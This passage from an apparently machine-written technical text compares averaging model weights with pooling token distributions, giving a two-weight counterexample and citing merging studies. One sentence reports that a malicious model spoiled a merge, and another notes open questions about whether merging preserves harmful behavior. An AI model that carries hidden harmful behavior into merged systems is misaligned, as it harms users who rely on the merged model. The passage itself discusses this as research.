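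Averaging model weights can violate even whole-distribution unanimity, which most pools of distributions satisfy. For example, a network that multiplies its input by two weights in turn returns the input unchanged if both weights are 1 or both are −1. Averaging these two networks makes both weights 0, so the output is always zero, even though the original networks agreed on every input.

Chegini and colleagues rely on the observation that models fine-tuned from one starting point often stay in the same low-error region, where averaging their weights works well. If the models are close enough that token scores change almost linearly between them, averaging the weights nearly averages the scores, which gives approximately the geometric pool rescaled at each token. That approximation doesn't extend to models from different companies, whose weights may not even have the same dimensions. *Theoretical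 Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* notes that the method has no theoretical guarantees. A malicious model ruined one of the merges described earlier even though it started from the same checkpoint as the others.

In a rough comparison from Sun and colleagues, the average of three specialists' weights scored 26.7, while a student trained toward an equal-weight token pool of the same specialists scored 28.0. The student had extra training, so pooling may not explain the whole difference. *SALSA* also leaves the safety question open, because its two source models differed only by random seed and neither had a harmful behavior that averaging could dilute or preserve.
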